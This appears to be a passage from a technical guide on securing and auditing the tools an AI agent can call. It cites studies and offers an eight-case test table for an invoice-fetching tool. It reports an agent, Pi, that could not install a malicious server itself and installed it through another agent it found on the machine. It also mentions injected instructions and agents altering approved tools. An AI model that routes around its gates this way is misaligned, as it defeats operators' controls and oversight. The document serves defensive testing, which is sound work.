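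The agent must not be able to edit the log. Enclawed also chains the entries by including in each one a hash that depends on the entry before. If someone deletes or alters an entry, the hashes no longer match. This exposes tampering but doesn't restore the lost entry, so a copy on another machine is still worth keeping.

Someone also has to review the log. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of agents built on smaller models, recommends alerting a person whenever a tool runs outside its declared scope. The host's checks should prevent this, so even one such alert means the gate has failed. Refusals are less urgent, but a sudden run of them may mean that the provider has changed its service or that the agent is following an injected instruction.

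### Withdrawing a tool

Withdrawing a tool during a conversation shows whether the host enforces its rules at each call. If the host checks its registry only when a conversation starts, the model can keep calling the tool until the conversation ends. To prevent this, the host has to look up the tool's state each time the model calls it.

Larger organisations often distribute the list of approved servers to many machines, which takes time. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* describes clients that fetch the list when they start and typically again every 24 hours. The client shuts down a removed server at the next fetch. With a 24-hour interval, a removal made at a random time would take 12 hours on average to reach a given machine, and up to 24. If a tool is leaking data, the operator should first cancel its credential with the provider, because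 that stops every copy of the tool from using the credential.

AWS also recommends setting an expiry date for each tool's security review and automatically removing the tool after that date. This removes tools that everyone has forgotten. It would also make `fetch_invoice` stop working if nobody renewed its review, so the host should warn the office manager a few weeks ahead.

In Amazon's gateway for agents, a newly added tool is immediately available to any agent that can reach the gateway, unless the operator has added a default-deny policy. AWS warns that the gateway alone doesn't deny calls by default.

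### How to test a gate

Reading the configuration isn't enough, as the faults in IronClaw's name check showed. Two recent studies suggest how to test a gate in practice.

*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (Gore, 2026) presents 23 short tests for coding agents, each scored as a pass, a fail or a *mixed* result worth half a point. A result was mixed if, for instance, the agent failed to change a system setting only because it lacked a password, and not because the control under test stopped it.

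Gore ran the tests on two commercial agents, then added a sandbox, a skill scanner, limits on tools and a filter for malicious content. Claude Code's score rose from 60.9 to 87.0 per cent, and the score for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose from 45.7 to 69.6 per cent. The content filter didn't improve either agent's score, and it blocked the skill scanner after wrongly classifying it as an attack. Gore then built the other three controls into an installable agent called SHarD, which passed all 14 tests of those controls.

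These scores show that the controls can work, but not how often. The tool-limits category had only two tests, so one changed result moved its score by 50 points. Gore also designed the tests as basic checks and didn't try a wide range of attacks.

Gore asked an agent called Pi to install a malicious MCP server, which Pi had no built-in way to do. Pi searched the computer, found a copy of Claude Code and installed the server there. A tester who checked only Pi's settings would have concluded that the gate had worked.

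*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) studied how security restrictions affect coding agents. Before each run, the study's software tested the restrictions by trying forbidden actions, both directly and indirectly, and checking that permitted actions still worked. If a required test failed, the software discarded the attempt and started again in a fresh environment.

The office manager's auditor can borrow several habits from these studies:

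- Pair each forbidden action with a permitted one, because a gate that refuses everything would pass every test of refusal.
- Send the test calls to the host directly. In one of Gore's tests, the model happened to become suspicious and avoided the attack without the relevant control, which it didn't do again in similar tests.
- Look for the effect as well as the error message. Metere's tests counted network requests, so a call that the host reported as refused but sent anyway would have shown up.

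### Eight tests for fetch_invoice

The auditor works on a copy of the host that has a fake billing key. A test server replaces api.billing.example, holds a few fake invoices and records every request. The auditor first reads invoice 1042 through `fetch_invoice`. If this read fails, later refusals don't show that the gate works, because the setup itself may be broken.

The reasons in the last column are suggestions, since every program words them differently.

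| Case | What the auditor does | Expected result | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clash with a built-in name | submits the tool under the name `http` | the host refuses, and the built-in `http` still opens a test page | registration refused, `name_protected` |
| Missing permission file | submits a copy without the file and tries to use it | the host rejects the copy, or registers it and refuses all its web requests | refused, `no_permissions` |
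| Undeclared secret | submits a copy that maps a second false key without listing it among its secrets | the host refuses, and neither key reaches the test server | request refused, `secret_not_declared` |
| Forbidden method | sends `DELETE` for invoice 1042 | the host refuses, and the invoice is still there | request refused, `method_not_allowed` |
| Forbidden domain | sends `GET` to another domain that the auditor controls | the host refuses, and nothing arrives | request refused, `domain_not_allowed` |
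| Edit after approval | changes one word of the approved description, then publishes | the host refuses to publish | publication refused, `hash_mismatch` |
| Approval by the author | approves a new version from the agent's account | the host refuses, and the version stays submitted | approval refused, `author_is_reviewer` |
| Withdrawn tool | withdraws the tool and calls it from a conversation that was already open | the host refuses, and no request arrives | call refused, `tool_withdrawn` |

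The auditor should repeat the name test with a built-in tool disabled, because IronClaw 0.22.0 stopped reserving a built-in tool's name once the tool was switched off. The auditor should also repeat the approval test from a subagent and from a scheduled job, since both count as the same author as the agent.

The auditor should also try to edit the published copy of the tool from both the agent's account and the operator's account. The agent's edit should fail. The operator's edit will succeed, and the host should then detect the changed hash before it runs the tool again. A host that compares hashes only at publication would pass the test in the table but fail this one.

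After the withdrawal test, the auditor should also check that the host has removed the tool's credential mapping.

A test passes only if the request never arrives and the log correctly records the gate's refusal. If the `DELETE` request fails because the test server was down, the invoice survives even though the gate did nothing. The log can also record a refusal for a request that arrived anyway, which is worse because the operator would trust the log.

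Running all the tests might take an afternoon the first time. A script can then repeat them after every host upgrade. The method and domain tests are quick enough to run before each monthly job, and the job shouldn't start if either forbidden request gets through.

### False refusals, delay and reviewer time

Davidovich and colleagues provide the best figures on how restrictions affect agents' success and costs. They gave 12 coding agents 89 tasks, first with full access and then with a limited set of domains, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, every agent's completion rate fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and its average cost per task rose by between 16 and 167 per cent. The agent whose completion rate fell least had the largest rise in cost.

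Part of this loss came from seven tasks that the strict policy made impossible. On the other 82, the average success rate still fell from 72.5 to 65.1 per cent. The agents rarely gave up early. More often they ran out of time or finished with a wrong answer. Runs that hit the network limit recorded more than ten blocked requests on average. The study didn't test whether the rules stopped attacks.

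The drop in success was also predictable from whether a task's standard solution still worked under the strict rules. On the 50 tasks where it did, success fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 per cent. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 per cent. An operator can therefore learn a lot about the likely drop by carrying out a job once under the new rules before giving it to the agent. These were software tasks, so success may fall much less for an agent that copies invoices.

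To measure false refusals, the office manager can run last month's thirty invoices through the gate and count how many requests it blocks. If it blocks none, a false refusal rate as high as 10 per cent is unlikely, because all thirty requests would then get through only about 4 per cent of the time, but a rate of 2 or 3 per cent is still possible. The log will give a better estimate after a few months if somebody marks which refusals were mistakes.

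Delay depends almost entirely on the kind of check. A filter like Uppala's would add less than 0.05 seconds in total to all thirty calls. In Gore's tests, installing skills took from 1 minute 49 seconds to 8 minutes 13 seconds with the scanner, versus 18 to 30 seconds without it. That is slow, but the agent waits only when it installs something. A prompt that a person must answer can delay a job until the next morning.

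Reviewer time is the easiest burden to underestimate. If the host required approval for every call to `fetch_invoice` and each answer took 20 seconds, the office manager would spend ten minutes a month on prompts, probably with less and less care. Naik cites a report by Anthropic that Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of prompts and made worse decisions as the number of prompts grew. The 93 per cent figure doesn't show how many approvals were wrong, since most requests may have been harmless.

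For `fetch_invoice`, a ten-minute review of each version can replace these monthly prompts. The host still checks the domain, method, secret and version automatically at every call. A tool that could pay an invoice should need approval for every call, and with only a few payments a month, the office manager would probably still read each prompt.
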